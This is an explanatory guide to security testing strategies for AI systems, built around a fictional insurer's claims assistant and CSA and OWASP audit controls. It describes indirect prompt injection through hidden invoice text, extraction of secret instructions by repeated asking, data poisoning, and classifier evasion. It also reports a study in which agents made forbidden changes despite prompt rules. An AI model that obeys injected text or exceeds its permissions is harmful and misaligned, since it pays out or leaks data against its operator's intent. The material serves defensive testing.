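# Security testing strategies for AI systems and how auditors verify them

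## The parts of an AI system and the ordinary methods of security testing

Security testing is an authorised search for weaknesses in a computer system. An AI security testing strategy is an organisation's approved document stating which parts of its AI system it tests, for which threats, how, when, by whom and against what pass criteria. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, requires such a strategy in its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls for AI, and auditors who use the catalogue check for it.

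Security testing of an AI system covers more than the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that chatbots, self-driving cars and AI agents mostly consist of one or more models inside many layers of traditional software. Engineers had tested such software for decades before it included these models, and their methods still apply to most of the system.

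### The parts

A model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which nobody writes by hand. During training, software sets them by running examples through the model, measuring the errors and adjusting the parameters to make the errors smaller. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce an output from an input, and it normally leaves the parameters unchanged.

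A language model takes in text and produces text. It computes how probable each possible next fragment is, given the text so far. Software picks one fragment, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A predictive model instead returns a score, a class or a forecast. *AI security testing* gives fraud detection, image recognition and product recommendation as examples. The guide is from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit whose volunteers write security guidance for the software industry.

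A language model has no access to a company's records on its own. With retrieval, ordinary software searches a store of documents before the model answers and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, without changing the model's parameters. OWASP treats retrieval as a second input channel alongside the user's question, with its own rules about who may see what.

An agent is a language model with tools, which are functions that do something outside the conversation, such as querying a database or making a payment. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names the function and the values to use. Other software executes the request and returns the result to the model, which may then produce another call. In its general overview of AI security, OWASP compares agents to voice assistants that can control the heating and send emails, and says the owner would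 want to be consulted before an assistant sent a thousand emails.

An application programming interface (API) is an agreed way for one program to send requests to another. Companies commonly rent language models through a provider's API. Their software sends text to the API and receives text back. Application logic is the ordinary code around a model, which determines what the model receives, what it may trigger and what happens to its output. Changes to that code reach users through a release pipeline, an automated sequence that builds and tests each new version, then puts it into service. This pipeline is often called CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery.

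### An insurer's claims assistant

Consider a fictional insurer that sells household policies and runs a claims assistant. Customers use it through a chat window on the insurer's website. The language model behind the window belongs to an outside provider, and the insurer pays for access through the provider's API. The insurer's own staff built the rest:

- a retrieval system over policy documents and claim files;
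- a tool that pays claims up to 500 euros;
- a fraud classifier, which is a predictive model that the insurer's data scientists trained on past claims;
- an API through which brokers file and follow claims for their clients.

One claim, for a hall carpet worth 320 euros, passes through all of it.

1. The customer logs in, writes that a washing-machine hose burst, and uploads the carpet shop's invoice as a PDF. Application logic checks the login and extracts the text of the invoice.
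2. The retrieval system searches its store and returns the policy's clause on water damage, along with the file of an earlier claim by the same customer.
3. Application logic sends the claim's figures (the amount, the age of the policy, the number of earlier claims) to the fraud classifier. The classifier returns 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above 0.7 would send the claim to a human handler.
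4. Application logic joins the insurer's standing instructions, the customer's message, the invoice text and the retrieved passages into one input and sends it to the provider's API.
5. The language model returns a tool call to pay 320 euros. Before any money moves, application logic should check that the claim belongs to the customer who logged in, that the amount does not exceed 500 euros and that the fraud score is low enough.
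6. The payment tool transfers the money and reports success. The model produces a short message to the customer, and the website displays it.
7. The customer's broker, whose software queries the broker API every evening, sees the claim marked as paid.
8. The claim file joins the store that the retrieval system searches. At the next retraining it also joins the examples from which the fraud classifier learns.

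The final step matters for security because it feeds past input back into the system. Text that a customer uploaded in March can reappear in the language model's input in June, and a false claim that the insurer paid without noticing it was false will count as honest when the classifier is next trained. An attack that plants such records is called data poisoning.

### The ordinary methods

Static analysis, or static application security testing (SAST), examines code without running it. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likens a scanner to a human reviewer reading the code. Developers can use static analysis as soon as they have written a few lines. At the insurer, it might find the secret key for the provider's API in the source code, a mistake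 that running the program is unlikely to reveal. The guidelines list authentication and access control among the things that are hard to check with static tools, so a scan could easily miss a fault that lets one broker open another broker's claims. The tools also raise false alarms, which somebody has to sort through.

Dynamic application security testing (DAST) works on the running program. A web application scanner fills in the insurer's forms, presses the buttons and checks the responses for signs of a problem, such as the name of an internal database table in an error message. False alarms are rarer because the findings come from how the program actually behaved. However, DAST covers only the inputs tried, which can't include every possible input.

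Fuzzing is a form of dynamic testing in which a program, the fuzzer, generates huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs and monitors the system for crashes and other gross failures. The part of the claims assistant that reads PDF invoices is an obvious target. Purely random input seldom gets far. A date field, for example, rejects almost every random string at the first check, so the code that handles leap years rarely runs. Better fuzzers therefore alter valid samples, build inputs from a formal description of the format, or track which paths through the code they have not yet reached. When a fuzzer causes a crash, developers can keep the input and run it against every later version.

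Vulnerability scanning compares machines and services with a database of known flaws. A scan could show the insurer that its web server runs a version with a published vulnerability. Another NIST document, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), describes scanning as a fairly quick way to measure exposure to surface vulnerabilities, but notes that scanners produce many false positives and depend on frequent updates. It adds that they rate each weakness separately, although several minor ones may together give an attacker a way in.

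In penetration testing, human testers look for those combinations. They imitate real attackers and try to get past a system's defences under rules agreed beforehand. They exploit flaws to confirm that they exist, whereas a scanner may only report that they might. A tester at the insurer might learn how the system numbers its claims from an overly detailed error message, then use a missing check in the broker API to download other people's files one number at a time. The work is slow, needs expertise and can damage live systems. Scarfone and colleagues suggested that once a year may be enough, with cheaper scans in between. Automated tests can run far more often, and Black and colleagues mention running them at every commit, when a developer submits a change.

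Red teaming extends the test from the system to the organisation. NIST's glossary entry *red team* describes a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an enterprise's security posture, and to show what works for the defenders as well as what fails. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* treats red-team exercises as an extension of penetration testing that may include deception by email, telephone or in person. The insurer's red team might phone a claims handler, pose as a broker who has lost a password, and then see how long a run of 490-euro payments continues before anyone questions it.

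### Loose use of "penetration test" and "red team"

Buyers and sellers do not keep to these definitions, and in finance "penetration testing" and "red teaming" can refer to the same exercise. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs the computer security of financial firms, defines "threat-led penetration testing" as a framework that delivers a "(red team) test" of critical live systems (Advisera, *DORA Chapter 1 Article 3*). The euro area's central banks run a matching framework for what they call ethical red-teaming. Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025) reports that they revised it to fit DORA's rules on penetration testing.

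With AI the confusion is worse, because "red teaming" can also mean trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises and a large body of research, and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success. The exercises ran for one round or several, with teams that ranged from hand-picked experts to crowdworkers on a time limit. In one exercise, the crowdworkers kept returning to the same kind of harmful output because it was easy to get. Sellers also blur the terms. Schellman, an assessment firm that offers such tests, wrote in a post published by Cloud Security Alliance, *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), that a penetration test can also be called "AI Red Teaming".

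By February 2026, "jailbreak-only" testing was common enough that OWASP published a guide, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, to help buyers distinguish it from serious adversarial testing. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its rules. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reported that many buyers still could not tell whether a vendor would test a system's real behaviour or run a packaged set of prompts. The title of a test report is therefore poor evidence of what the testers did, and a reader needs to know which parts of the system they attacked, what access they had and how long they spent.

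### Why an AI system needs these methods and more

An attacker has no reason to care whether a weakness lies in the model or in the code around it. The insurer's provider secures its own servers, but the insurer must still protect its API keys, control how its website displays the model's output, and keep logs that would reveal a runaway bill. The Cloud Security Alliance post lists all three for firms that rent a model. Specialists have tended to examine either the model or the surrounding software. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of published red-team work that found no attacks on AI components in the papers on conventional teams, and no scanning or exploitation of ordinary software in the papers on AI teams. Published papers leave out much commercial practice, so the real gap may be narrower. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also argues that the field focuses on the model and neglects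 how it works inside an application.

Conventional methods do not cover the model itself. Black and colleagues include machine-learning code among the kinds of software that need specialised testing in addition to their minimum standard.

A model's weakness may not correspond to any line of code. Suppose a fraudster claims 480 euros for a bicycle that never existed, and the insurer's classifier gives the claim a fraud score of 0.81. He withdraws it and files two claims for 240 euros a week apart, and each scores 0.35. The code that runs the classifier is correct, so static analysis finds nothing, and a web scanner detects only normal responses. The fault is spread across the model's parameters. Black and colleagues recommend that tests execute at least 80 per cent of a program's statements, but even thorough coverage would not help here, because honest and fraudulent claims pass through the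 same statements.

Flaws in AI systems are also harder to fix. Sinha and colleagues note that a small code change often removes a conventional vulnerability, whereas over a decade of research on inputs that fool image classifiers has made little progress on robustness. They add that ordinary computing has similarly persistent flaws, such as Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors. Engineers manage Spectre by blocking known attacks and adding safeguards against others, and much AI security works the same way.

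The same question can also get different answers on different runs, because software usually picks a language model's next fragment of text partly at random. A tester asks the claims assistant twenty times for the fraud score at which a human takes over, which it has standing instructions to keep secret. It declines nineteen times and gives the figure on the twentieth. A conventional test that asks only once would most likely have missed the leak. OWASP tells testers to repeat attacks and report how often each one succeeds.

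Finally, data can act as instructions. An older form of this problem is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. Scarfone and colleagues describe a web application that places a user's entry directly into a database query. If the user types SQL commands and the application fails to filter them, the database may execute them. The standard remedy is to send the query and the entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. Language models have no equally firm separation. Developers can label the parts of the input, but the model processes all of it as one sequence of text, and nothing guarantees that it will treat an invoice purely as information.

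OWASP gives the example of a support ticket containing a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, for the model to fetch the main database password and put it in the reply. At the insurer, the carpet shop's invoice could contain a hidden sentence stating that a supervisor has already approved 500 euros. This is called indirect prompt injection because the text arrives inside a document. The invoice is a valid PDF with no malicious code, so a virus scanner would not flag it and the program that reads invoices would not crash.

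## What counts as a security testing strategy for AI

The insurer cannot test every part of the claims assistant against every possible attack, so it has to choose which tests to run, how often to run them, and how bad a result must be to stop a release. Control AIS-05 in the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) requires organisations to make those choices in advance, in the form of a strategy.

### Control AIS-05 and its origin

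A control is a measure an organisation takes to reduce a risk. AIS-05, a control in the AICM's "Application & Interface Security" domain, requires a testing strategy that includes "criteria for acceptance of new information systems, upgrades and new versions". The strategy must provide assurance that applications are secure and keep the organisation compliant, while letting it deliver software on schedule. Organisations should automate the testing where they can.

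Nothing in that wording is specific to AI, because the control comes from the Cloud Controls Matrix, the alliance's older catalogue for cloud computing. An early version had one broad application security control that required organisations to design, develop, deploy and test applications according to leading industry standards. Version 4.0 split its content into several controls, according to csf.tools' *AIS-01*, a reference page on the old control. One of these was AIS-05, then titled "Automated Application Security Testing". The AICM keeps the number but drops "Automated" from the title.

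Cloud Security Alliance (2025) released the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) in July 2025 with 243 controls in 18 domains. Version 1.1 followed in June 2026 with 247 controls, still in 18 domains. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, describes it as a superset of the current cloud catalogue, which has 207 controls in 17 domains (Cloud Security Alliance, *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1*, 2026). Of the 40 controls the AICM adds, 13 form a separate domain, Model Security, which covers topics such as poisoned models and parameter protection. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* lists this domain among the changes in version 1.1, but Bregkou dates it to the first release.

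### Six checks for application providers

The alliance also publishes auditing guidelines, with a separate set for each role that an organisation can play. An application provider builds the application that end users see on top of a model, as the insurer does. In Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), auditors get six checks for AIS-05:

1. An AI-specific security testing strategy exists. It covers application logic, AI components (the examples are language models, machine-learning models and training data), APIs and user interactions.
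2. Continuous, automated AI security testing forms part of the release pipeline and of the process for changing infrastructure.
3. The tests cover threats specific to AI, such as prompt injection, data leaking through a model's output, and simulated misuse.
4. The organisation tracks the results.
5. It fixes the problems it finds and improves its security controls as a result.
6. The testing follows relevant AI security standards, and the organisation reviews it periodically.

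The strategy has five areas to cover, counting models and training data separately: application logic, models, training data, APIs and user interactions. The insurer's language model and its fraud classifier both fall under models, though testers attack them in very different ways.

The control requires acceptance criteria, but none of the six checks mentions them. An auditor who relied only on those checks could pass a firm that tests thoroughly and fixes what it finds but has never decided which results would block a release. However, the guidelines call for professional judgment, and a careful auditor would also consult the control's wording.

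Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) recommends that developers use static analysis, dynamic testing, automated penetration testing and security tests at every commit. These should cover the application's code and its integration with AI components. The advice for AIS-05 doesn't mention any attacks on a model, so a development team could follow all of it and still fail the check on prompt injection.

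### Five roles

The checks change with the role, as the table shows. Among the threats, evasion means changing an input so that a predictive model gets it wrong, and model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. In a chaining attack, the attacker uses one component's output to reach the next.

| Role | What the organisation does | What auditors look for under AIS-05 |
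|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models that others build on | Tests of training pipelines, inference APIs and deployment environments; adversarial tests for evasion, extraction, poisoning and misuse; a record of changes since the previous version |
| Orchestrated service provider | Supplies platforms that connect and govern models | A strategy for whole workflows; tests of orchestration logic, model updates and dependencies on other services; chaining attacks, misconfigurations and leaks |
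| Application provider | Builds the application that end users see | The six checks above |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the infrastructure that hosts AI systems | Policies and procedures for security testing; security criteria for new systems; AI-specific steps in the release process; continuous improvement |
| AI customer | Uses AI services, platforms or applications | Security validation of AI bought from others; regular tests with AI-specific abuse cases; fixes; evidence that the provider's testing keeps up with changes |

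Each list depends on what the organisation controls. Only the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) names evasion, extraction and poisoning. Under the control on secure development, the same guidelines warn that standard static and dynamic tools cannot capture AI-specific threats. They also require a record of changes, which makes sense because retraining can change a model's behaviour without changing its code.

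The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) concentrates on the connections between components, since two services that are each safe alone may not be safe together. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) stays closest to the control's origin and prints the older cloud checks below the new ones. Of the five sets, only this one mentions criteria for new systems in its AIS-05 checks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) has the lightest requirements, and its AIS-05 checks refer to validation and tests but never to a strategy.

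### The insurer's roles

One firm can hold several roles at once. The insurer is an application provider because it built the claims assistant, and an AI customer because it rents the language model. It also trained the fraud classifier, but it is not strictly a model provider, which the AICM defines as an organisation that distributes models for others to build on. The insurer keeps the classifier to itself. Because the classifier has no outside supplier, nobody else will test it for evasion or check its training data for planted claims, so the insurer should apply the model-provider checks to it. If the insurer later sold the claims assistant as a platform to smaller insurers, it would also become an orchestrated service provider.

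OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* recommends recording responsibilities for each component instead of giving the whole product one label. A firm that uses a hosted model remains responsible for its application, its prompts, the data it retrieves, the permissions of its tools, the handling of output, and monitoring. The insurer must therefore test these itself:

- the code that checks a payment before money moves;
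- the retrieval store and the rules on who may see which claim file;
- the fraud classifier and its training data;
- the broker API and the chat window;
- the language model's behaviour inside the claims assistant, with the insurer's own instructions and tools in place.

A company that uses another company's model needs evidence from the provider about what it cannot test itself, including the provider's tests against poisoning, the security of its servers, and how it tests new versions. The company also needs notice before a new version replaces the old one. If the company rents its own servers, it needs similar evidence from the cloud company.

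That evidence may be hard to get. OWASP AI Exchange advises customers to turn any control they cannot apply themselves into a requirement for the supplier, and then to verify the supplier's evidence, but it also says that model providers are usually not very open about their security measures. Under the alliance's implementation guidelines, providers share information about their secure development only as far as their own disclosure policies allow. The insurer can still attack the rented model through its own application, but that reveals little about the model's training data.

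### What separates a strategy from its neighbours

A document counts as a security testing strategy only if it is approved and contains every element of the definition, from the parts tested to the pass criteria. Firms often have something similar that fails to meet one or more of these requirements.

A policy sets rules for the whole organisation, and the AICM covers application security policies in a separate control, AIS-01. The insurer's policy might require a security test of every customer-facing system before release. That requirement would apply equally to a website with no AI. The strategy for the claims assistant specifies what the requirement leaves out, including whether testers should hide instructions in an invoice.

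A test plan is narrower than a strategy. It might assign two testers to the week of 9 March and give them a copy of the system, 12 invented customers and 40 prepared invoices. The strategy gives the reason for testing invoices and sets how often the test is repeated.

Testing tools, penetration tests and red-team exercises can all serve as methods within a security testing strategy, but each can leave gaps. A tool that only sends attack prompts to language models does not test a fraud classifier, however often it runs. A penetration test covers one version of the system within an agreed scope, and its result can be out of date after the next change to an assistant's standing instructions. A red team follows whichever route works and may never test the other parts of the system.

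The text of AIS-05 specifies little about a strategy's contents beyond acceptance criteria and automation. The auditors' checks and OWASP's general steps for testing supply most of the rest. At a minimum, the insurer's strategy would need:

- Scope: the parts of the claims assistant, by name, and the supplier responsible for each part the insurer does not run.
- Threat model: who might attack, by what route, and what harm would follow.
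- Methods: the kind of test for each threat, including tests by hand where automation is no use.
- Frequency: at every release, at every retraining of the classifier, whenever the provider changes the language model, and at fixed intervals for slower tests.
- Owners: a named person for each test, and one with authority to stop a release.
- Acceptance criteria: for example, that no test input leads to a payment above 500 euros.
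- Handling of findings: where staff record a weakness, who fixes it, by what date, and who repeats the test afterwards.
- Review: once a year, and after any incident or new tool.

None of the six checks includes whether a test has an owner, but if no one is named as responsible for a test, nobody has to explain why it stopped running.

### From threat model to coverage matrix

A threat model starts from a long catalogue of possible attacks and reduces it to the ones worth testing. OWASP AI Exchange puts the work as three questions: which threats apply to the system in theory, how they could realistically happen, and what the impact would be. It provides a decision tree for the purpose. For the insurer, the main branches come out like this:

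- Can an attacker write to a language model whose output could cause harm? Yes. Any customer can write to the assistant, and the assistant can pay claims. Direct prompt injection applies.
- Does the system insert untrusted data into the model's input? Yes, invoices and old claim files. Indirect prompt injection applies.
- Who trains the models? The provider trains the language model, so the insurer depends on the provider to keep poisoned data out. The insurer trains the classifier and must guard against data poisoning itself.
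- Does a model classify things? The classifier separates honest claims from suspicious ones, so evasion applies.
- Can a model trigger actions? Yes, payments of up to 500 euros, which raises the impact of the other threats.

The same method removes threats from the list. Evasion matters only where somebody gains from a wrong answer. OWASP AI Exchange contrasts a spammer, who wants a filter to fail, with a patient who sends in a photo of a skin complaint and normally wants the right diagnosis. People who file false insurance claims, like spammers, gain from a wrong answer. A firm also need not defend against attempts to reconstruct its training data if that data is not sensitive. The insurer's claim files contain addresses and household finances, so this threat stays on its list.

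To turn the threat model into tests, the insurer first draws the flow of data, instructions and actions through the system, lists the parts it passes through and gives each an owner. It then sets the parts against the threats in a table called a coverage matrix. Each cell gives the test, its depth and its frequency. A cell without a test is marked "not applicable" if the threat model rules the threat out for that part or assigns it to another row, and "untested" if the threat applies but nobody tests for it.

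| Part | Manipulated input | Planted data | Disclosure or copying | Wrongful payments or runaway costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application logic | Fuzzing of the invoice reader, weekly | Not applicable | Requests for other customers' claims, every release | 80 forged tool calls, every release |
| Language model (rented) | 200 injection attempts, 10 runs each, every release | Untested; no evidence from the provider | 50 attempts to extract the standing instructions, every release | Untested |
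| Retrieval store | 40 invoices with hidden instructions, quarterly | Untested | Searches under two customers' accounts, every release | Not applicable |
| Fraud classifier | 300 altered claims, every retraining | 2,000 verified claims scored by old and new versions, every retraining | Untested | Not applicable |
| Training data | Not applicable | 100 false claims added to a copy, yearly | Attempts to read it from ordinary staff accounts, yearly | Not applicable |
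| Broker API | Malformed requests, weekly | Untested | Requests for other brokers' claims, every release | Floods of requests, twice a year |
| Chat window | 20 long conversations by human testers, yearly | Not applicable | Untested | Not applicable |

Six of the 28 cells are untested. The retrieval store is the most urgent to test, because every paid claim enters it automatically, so any policyholder can plant false facts there. The quarterly test uses hidden instructions and does not check whether a later search returns a false statement as fact. The insurer can do little about the language model's training except press the provider for evidence or accept the risk.

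OWASP tells testers of agents and retrieval systems to define minimum coverage in advance, including the depth of testing, and to report whatever they left untested as a finding. Each item marked "untested" then joins the same list as the discovered weaknesses, with an owner and either a test date or a signed acceptance of the risk. This rule removes an incentive to leave gaps out of the report but creates one to mislabel untested items as "not applicable", so the threat model has to give a reason for every exclusion.

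Filled cells also need scrutiny, because forty invoices that all contain the same English sentence are a much weaker test than forty with different wording, languages and hiding places. According to OWASP AI Exchange, an update to a model, prompt, retrieval source, tool, policy or threshold can invalidate earlier evidence, so the insurer should record all of their versions with each result.

### Areas, layers and kinds of testing

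Two OWASP publications divide the subject differently from the AICM, and a firm that uses them needs to translate. OWASP (2025) published version 1 of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025, with repeatable test cases in four layers. The guide's OWASP repository contains 32 of them: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for data. The AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project, distinguishes three kinds of testing:

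- conventional security testing, such as penetration tests;
- model performance validation, which compares a model's behaviour with its specification on a set of known examples;
- AI security testing, which simulates attacks on the model.

Performance validation is useful for security as well as quality control, because a lasting change in a model's answers may be a sign of poisoning.

| Area in the AICM check | Where the AI Testing Guide puts related tests | Main kinds of testing |
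|---|---|---|
| Application logic | Application and infrastructure, for example limits on agents and plugins | Conventional |
| Models | Model for evasion; application for prompt injection | AI security testing |
| Training data | Data for exposure; model and infrastructure for poisoning | Performance validation, AI security testing |
| APIs | Application for model extraction; infrastructure for resource exhaustion | Conventional, AI security testing |
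| User interactions | Application, for example unsafe output and over-reliance | Conventional, AI security testing |

The names can mislead, because a firm that ran only the guide's data tests would not test for poisoning, which the guide covers in its model and infrastructure layers. The data tests check whether training data leaks, whether it is diverse, and whether it includes harmful content or personal data without consent. None of the 32 titles mentions APIs or access control, so the test in which one broker requests another's claims has to come from conventional security testing.

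The guide is also broader than AIS-05 in places. OWASP presents it as a standard for trustworthiness, and it includes tests for hallucinations, biased content and explainability. An insurer has good reasons to run these tests, but they do little to show whether an attacker can break into the system.

### Borderline cases

A housing association that buys a finished chatbot to answer tenants' questions, and writes no code of its own, is an AI customer. The control still requires it to have a testing strategy, but two pages may be enough. The strategy would list the documents the chatbot can read, the accounts that can change its settings, the evidence the vendor must supply, and what happens when the vendor changes the model. It would also include abuse cases for staff to try, such as a tenant asking about a neighbour's rent arrears. For prompt injection, OWASP AI Exchange suggests looking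 first at tests by the supplier or others, and commissioning tests where none exist. The vendor's certificate alone would not qualify as a strategy, because the vendor never tested the chatbot with the association's documents.

A second firm has excellent tests but no document. Its pipeline runs thousands of attack prompts against every new version, and its engineers fix most findings within days. The firm still lacks a strategy, because its code records only the tests that exist. An auditor can't tell from the code whether the engineers considered data poisoning and set it aside for good reason or never thought of it, or who had the authority to accept the gap. The firm could fairly argue that AIS-05 uses the verb "implement", whereas AIS-01 explicitly requires organisations to document and approve their policies, and that test code is a more reliable record of methods and pass marks than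 a document nobody updates, but the auditor would still be missing this information. The firm is probably safer than a competitor with a polished document and no tests, and it could fix the problem in a few days with a coverage matrix that points to the test code and has a manager's approval.

A document is much worse if it reproduces OWASP's Top 10 risks for language model applications and promises to test for each, but names no system. Without a scope, nobody could check whether the firm had kept that promise. OWASP AI Exchange describes the Top 10 as a means of quick awareness and as intentionally incomplete. The list also concerns language models, so it leaves out the insurer's fraud classifier. Such a document might help with the check on alignment with standards, and its ten entries could become column headings in a coverage matrix. An auditor can quickly recognise one by replacing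 the company's name with another company's and seeing whether the text still reads correctly.

### A separate strategy or a chapter

The check for application providers refers to an "AI-specific" strategy, which some firms will read as requiring a separate document. A separate document is useful because conventional tools miss attacks on models, and the people who can test a classifier for evasion rarely work in the team that runs web scanners. Attack methods also change quickly, and a short document is easier to revise than a company-wide strategy that several departments must approve.

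The case for covering AI in a chapter of the existing testing strategy, rather than in a separate document, starts with the overlap between AI security and other security work. OWASP AI Exchange describes AI security as an extension of an organisation's existing security programme, and notes that most of the relevant controls are familiar unless the organisation trains its own models. AIS-05 itself covers applications in general. Separate documents also divide the testing, while a single attack can easily involve both parts. If a hidden sentence in an invoice leads the language model to request a payment, the AI testers may regard the payment check as ordinary software, while the application testers assume that the AI team has covered it. OWASP recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional testing for this reason. Sinha and colleagues found that published red-team work kept the two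 apart, which suggests that the risk is real.

For most firms, an AI chapter in the existing strategy is the better choice, as long as one coverage matrix spans the whole system and the chapter has its own owner and review date. A company that trains many models, or sells them, has enough material for a separate strategy, but it should still keep a single matrix. The insurer has one assistant and one classifier, so it can add a chapter and give the payment check a single owner.

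## Testing application logic, the code around the model

The insurer can write its 500-euro payment limit into the language model's standing instructions ("never pay more than 500 euros"), or it can have the program that carries out tool calls check the amount against the limit before any money moves. Customers with honest claims would notice no difference.

Only the comparison in the program is application logic. Testers can tell it apart from the instruction by asking whether the control would still hold if the model did whatever an attacker wanted. The comparison would still hold because it runs the same way whatever text the model produces, whereas a hijacked model would ignore the instruction.

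Some controls combine ordinary code with a model's output. The rule that sends claims with fraud scores above 0.7 to a human handler is ordinary code, but the score comes from the fraud classifier. A hijacked language model can't bypass the rule, but a fraudster can if the classifier gives a false claim a low score. An attacker may also get past a second language model that reviews the first one's answers, since the attacker's text may reach both.

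### Why permissions belong outside the model

The argument for enforcing permissions in code has four premises.

1. Outsiders can put text in front of the model, and such text can take it over.
2. Neither instructions nor training make a model's obedience certain. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, review 89 sources and accept that training reduces the rate of unauthorised requests. But they point out that compliance remains a matter of probability, and that nobody can formally verify it against every hostile input.
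3. The tool acts with the insurer's authority, whoever prompted the action. The bank receives a valid instruction from the insurer and cannot know that a sentence in a carpet invoice caused it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.
4. Some actions do harm as soon as they happen, so a later check of the model's answer comes too late.

Something that an attacker's text cannot rewrite must therefore approve or reject each call before it takes effect. Better models weaken the second premise, but an attacker who can keep retrying needs only one success.

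Vendors and standards bodies now give similar advice. AWS, which sells an authorisation product, tells customers that prompts alone are not enough to enforce authorisation. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) moved "Excessive Agency", the risk of giving a model too much power to act, to third place in its new Top 10 for language model applications. The Cloud Security Alliance has a separate control for agents in its AICM, AIS-11, and asks auditors to verify that technical means enforce the agents' boundaries.

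*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) compares rules in an agent's prompt with a checkpoint outside the model. The researchers gave agents built on four models 71 tasks in simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. With a minimal prompt, 8.1 per cent of trials ended in a forbidden change to the simulated system. Adding six explicit rules to the prompt reduced that to 5.5 per cent. When the researchers kept the rules and added the checkpoint, they saw no forbidden changes. They work for Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the checkpoint. The tasks concentrate on cases where a rule should apply, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often forbidden changes would occur in ordinary traffic.

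The main objection to strict enforcement is that it removes the autonomy that makes an agent useful. The same experiment gives this some support. With the checkpoint in place, the share of trials in which the agent did the requested job fell from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent. Part of that loss was intended, because the rules prohibited ten of the tasks outright and held two more for someone else to decide. The share of trials with useful work and no leak or forbidden change rose from 22.0 to 58.9 per cent. However, the rules let only five tasks through untouched, too few to show how often enforcement would block legitimate work. An insurer would have to measure that on its own claims.

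A firm can also enforce different rules for different risks. Surapani and colleagues suggest narrow permissions and logging for simple lookups, checks at the server for medium risks, and renewed human approval for payments and deletions. Applied literally, the approval rule would send every carpet claim to a handler and leave the assistant with little to do. If the code caps what the model can spend, the insurer knows the most that a hijacked model could pay out and can let the model handle small payments.

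### Forged tool calls

The most direct test leaves the model out. OWASP advises testers to send crafted tool calls straight to the layer that controls access. At the insurer, the test would go like this:

1. List every tool, every value it accepts and the rule for each value. *ToolFence* (2026) uses the example of a money-transfer tool with a recipient and an amount. A list that merely permits the tool leaves the model free to name any recipient.
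2. On a copy of the system connected to a simulated bank, log in as an invented customer and send a legitimate payment of 320 euros. It should succeed. If it doesn't, later refusals may only mean that the test setup is broken.
3. Change one value at a time: an amount of 900 euros, another customer's claim number, an unknown bank account, a claim with a fraud score of 0.9.
4. Send the same calls to the payment tool by any other route that reaches it, because a check protects nothing if calls can go around it.
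5. Read the simulated bank's ledger. An error message does not prove that no money moved.

The insurer runs the 80 forged calls in its coverage matrix at every release. The calls give the same result each time, and they find missing checks that would go unnoticed when a model never makes the forbidden request.

Suppose the insurer builds the payment limit both ways, tests each version, and runs 2,000 trials in which an invoice contains hidden instructions to overpay.

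| Where the 500-euro limit is | One forged call for 900 euros | 2,000 trials with hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | The bank pays 900 euros | The model requests too much in 6 trials, and the bank pays each time |
| Code that checks every call | The code rejects the call and logs it | The model requests too much in 6 trials, and the bank pays nothing |

The model is equally easy to deceive in both versions. The forged call exposes the problem with the version that has the limit in the prompt on the first attempt. If the insurer had run only 100 of the invoice trials on that version, it would have had about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no overpayment (0.997 to the power of 100) and might have concluded that the instruction worked.

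The position of the check also matters. Surapani and colleagues compare six possible positions and repeatedly find that checks closer to the model have more information about the task but are easier to bypass than checks closer to the resource. The insurer could therefore use its application logic to check who owns the claim and its payment service to enforce an absolute cap. Testers should switch off each check in turn on the copy to confirm that the other works alone.

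### Model output in browsers, databases and command lines

Programs often pass a model's output to other software. An outsider may have influenced that output, so the receiving program should treat it as untrusted, like text a stranger types into a web form. To test this, the insurer temporarily replaces the language model with a small program that returns hostile text chosen by the testers. The testers then check each place the text can go.

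- **Browser.** The replacement returns a short script that would display a harmless message if it ran. The page should show the script as plain characters. The testers also return a link to an image on a server of their own, with a claim number in the address. If the browser loads the image automatically, the claim number leaves the insurer without anyone clicking. Claims handlers' screens need the same test as the customer's chat window, since a script there would run with a handler's wider access.
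- **Database.** If the model supplies only a surname to search for, the testers return one that contains SQL commands, which the database should treat as plain text. If the model writes whole queries, the standard remedy for SQL injection does not help, because the command itself is untrusted. In that case the database account should be able to read a few tables and change none, and the testers return a command to delete a table and expect the database to reject it.
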